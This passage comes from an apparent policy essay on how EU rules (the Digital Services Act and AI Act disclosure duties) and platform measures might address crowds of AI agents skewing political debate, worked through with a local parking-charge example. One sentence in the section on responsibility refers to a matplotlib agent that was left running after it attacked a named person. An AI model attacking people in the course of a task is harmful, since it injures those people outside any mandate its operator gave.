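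This duty does not depend on an organizer. Platforms must consider whether intentional manipulation contributes to a risk, but other factors can contribute too. If the residents' agents distorted the debate about the parking charge on a large enough scale, the platform might have to respond even though none of the residents had done anything wrong. The Act also lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks, and that data could include the view counts needed to measure a platform's slant.

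The duty covers only very large platforms. TikTok easily qualifies, with 178 million monthly users in the EU according to its *Report March 2026* (2026), but a local newspaper's comment section does not. A dispute over one city's parking charge might also be too small to count as a systemic risk, even if similar disputes in a thousand cities would together count as one.

The main danger is that "negative effects on civic discourse" is vague enough to lead to limits on lawful speech. A platform that fears a fine may reduce the reach of any heated political topic, and a regulator may be quicker to judge a debate distorted when its own side is losing. Measures must be proportionate, which provides some protection, but there is no agreed standard for what an undistorted debate would look like.

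In the US, such a duty would probably face constitutional challenges. Even a California law that only required platforms to report on their moderation faced them. Federal courts found the part of the law requiring disclosures about categories of content unconstitutional, so TikTok's report under the law omits those disclosures.

### Disclosure duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure from providers, who develop AI systems or supply them under their own name, and from deployers, who use them. Three of its duties matter most here:

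- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video.
- Deployers who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

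These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, though an amendment that summer gave providers of systems already on the market a few more months to add the marks. The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The high-risk category includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, so it too depends on intent and would not cover a system whose political lean is accidental.

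None of the three disclosure duties requires coordination, but they are poorly suited to the residents' agents. The Act does not count people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional activity, so a retired resident whose agent posts about the parking charge would not have to disclose anything, while a consulting firm that ran the same agent for a client might. The provider's marks would still be in the text, but they are meant to be read by machines, and people reading the comments would see them only if the platform displayed them.

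Labeling every AI-written post would correct only part of readers' mistake. A label shows that AI wrote a post, but not that the same model wrote a thousand others. In the experiment where several agents shifted people's opinions more than one agent did, the participants knew they were talking to AI. Labels could also be unfair to people who need help with writing, since readers may dismiss what they have to say. That risk may be smaller than it seems, because labels did not make messages less persuasive in the labeling experiment described earlier. If that result holds generally, labels also do less to limit the influence of AI-written posts.

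### Who should be responsible

A rule can make the operators, the model developers or the platforms responsible for preventing the effect, even if nobody organized it.

It makes sense to hold the operator responsible when one agent causes identifiable harm. A duty to supervise would have applied to the operator of the matplotlib agent, who left it running after the attack on Scott Shambaugh. Such a duty would achieve much less against a one-sided crowd of agents. Each post about the parking charge may be lawful and mild, and stopping one of 10,000 equally active agents would remove only a ten-thousandth of the posts. Holding each operator responsible for the combined effect would mean punishing people because strangers happened to agree with them.

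Agent identification would make it easier to hold operators responsible for what their own agents do. But honest operators would register their agents and covert campaigns would not, so readers might trust unlabeled accounts more than they should. The rule would also need to distinguish agents from writing aids. If it defined agents too broadly, someone who dictates comments to an assistant because of a disability would have to register as a machine. Even a code that conceals the operator's name from the public could deter dissidents if the authorities could demand the name from whoever issues the codes.

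Developers have more leverage, because one change to a model affects every agent that runs on it. A rule could require them to test for political lean before release and publish the results, or to correct the lean. Correcting it is harder, because somebody has to decide what counts as neutral on the death penalty or a parking charge. A government that made this decision would be choosing the political slant of thousands of agents, and if it did so to move public opinion, it would become the organizer of an influence operation. Publishing the results avoids most of this danger, but operators might ignore them. Neither requirement would do much about modified copies of freely available models.

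Platforms can act on the total without judging anyone's intent. They could, for example, limit the share of views that go to agents. In the earlier example, agents had 40% of views, 70% of them for posts against the charge, and the average slant was −0.16. If a platform limited agents to 10% of views and people's evenly split posts took up the rest, the slant would be

$$0.1 \times (0.3 - 0.7) + 0.9 \times 0 = -0.04$$

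or a quarter as large. The platform would not have to decide which side was right, but it would need a reliable way to identify agents. The limit would also reduce the reach of residents who had carefully told their agents what to say. If 10,000 people sincerely oppose the charge and use agents to say so, this is collective action, and the limit would suppress it along with the accidental lean.

Ending payment for engagement would restrict speech less, because people could still post whatever they liked. TikTok already excludes the accounts of governments, politicians and political parties from its monetization programs. A platform could extend this exclusion to AI agents, or to all political posts. Excluding all political posts would take income from independent journalists and commentators, who may depend on it more than a state-funded outlet does.

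The EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which has operated under the Digital Services Act since July 2025, includes a commitment to cut off advertising money for disinformation. In its March 2026 report, TikTok described no new steps under this commitment and said it had not subscribed to the commitment's first measure. The commitment also would not stop accurate but one-sided posts from earning money.

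Removing platform payments would not have stopped the Veles site owners, who earned their money from ads on their own websites. It also would not affect an agent whose operator wants attention for its own sake, or a slant that comes from the model and costs the operator nothing.
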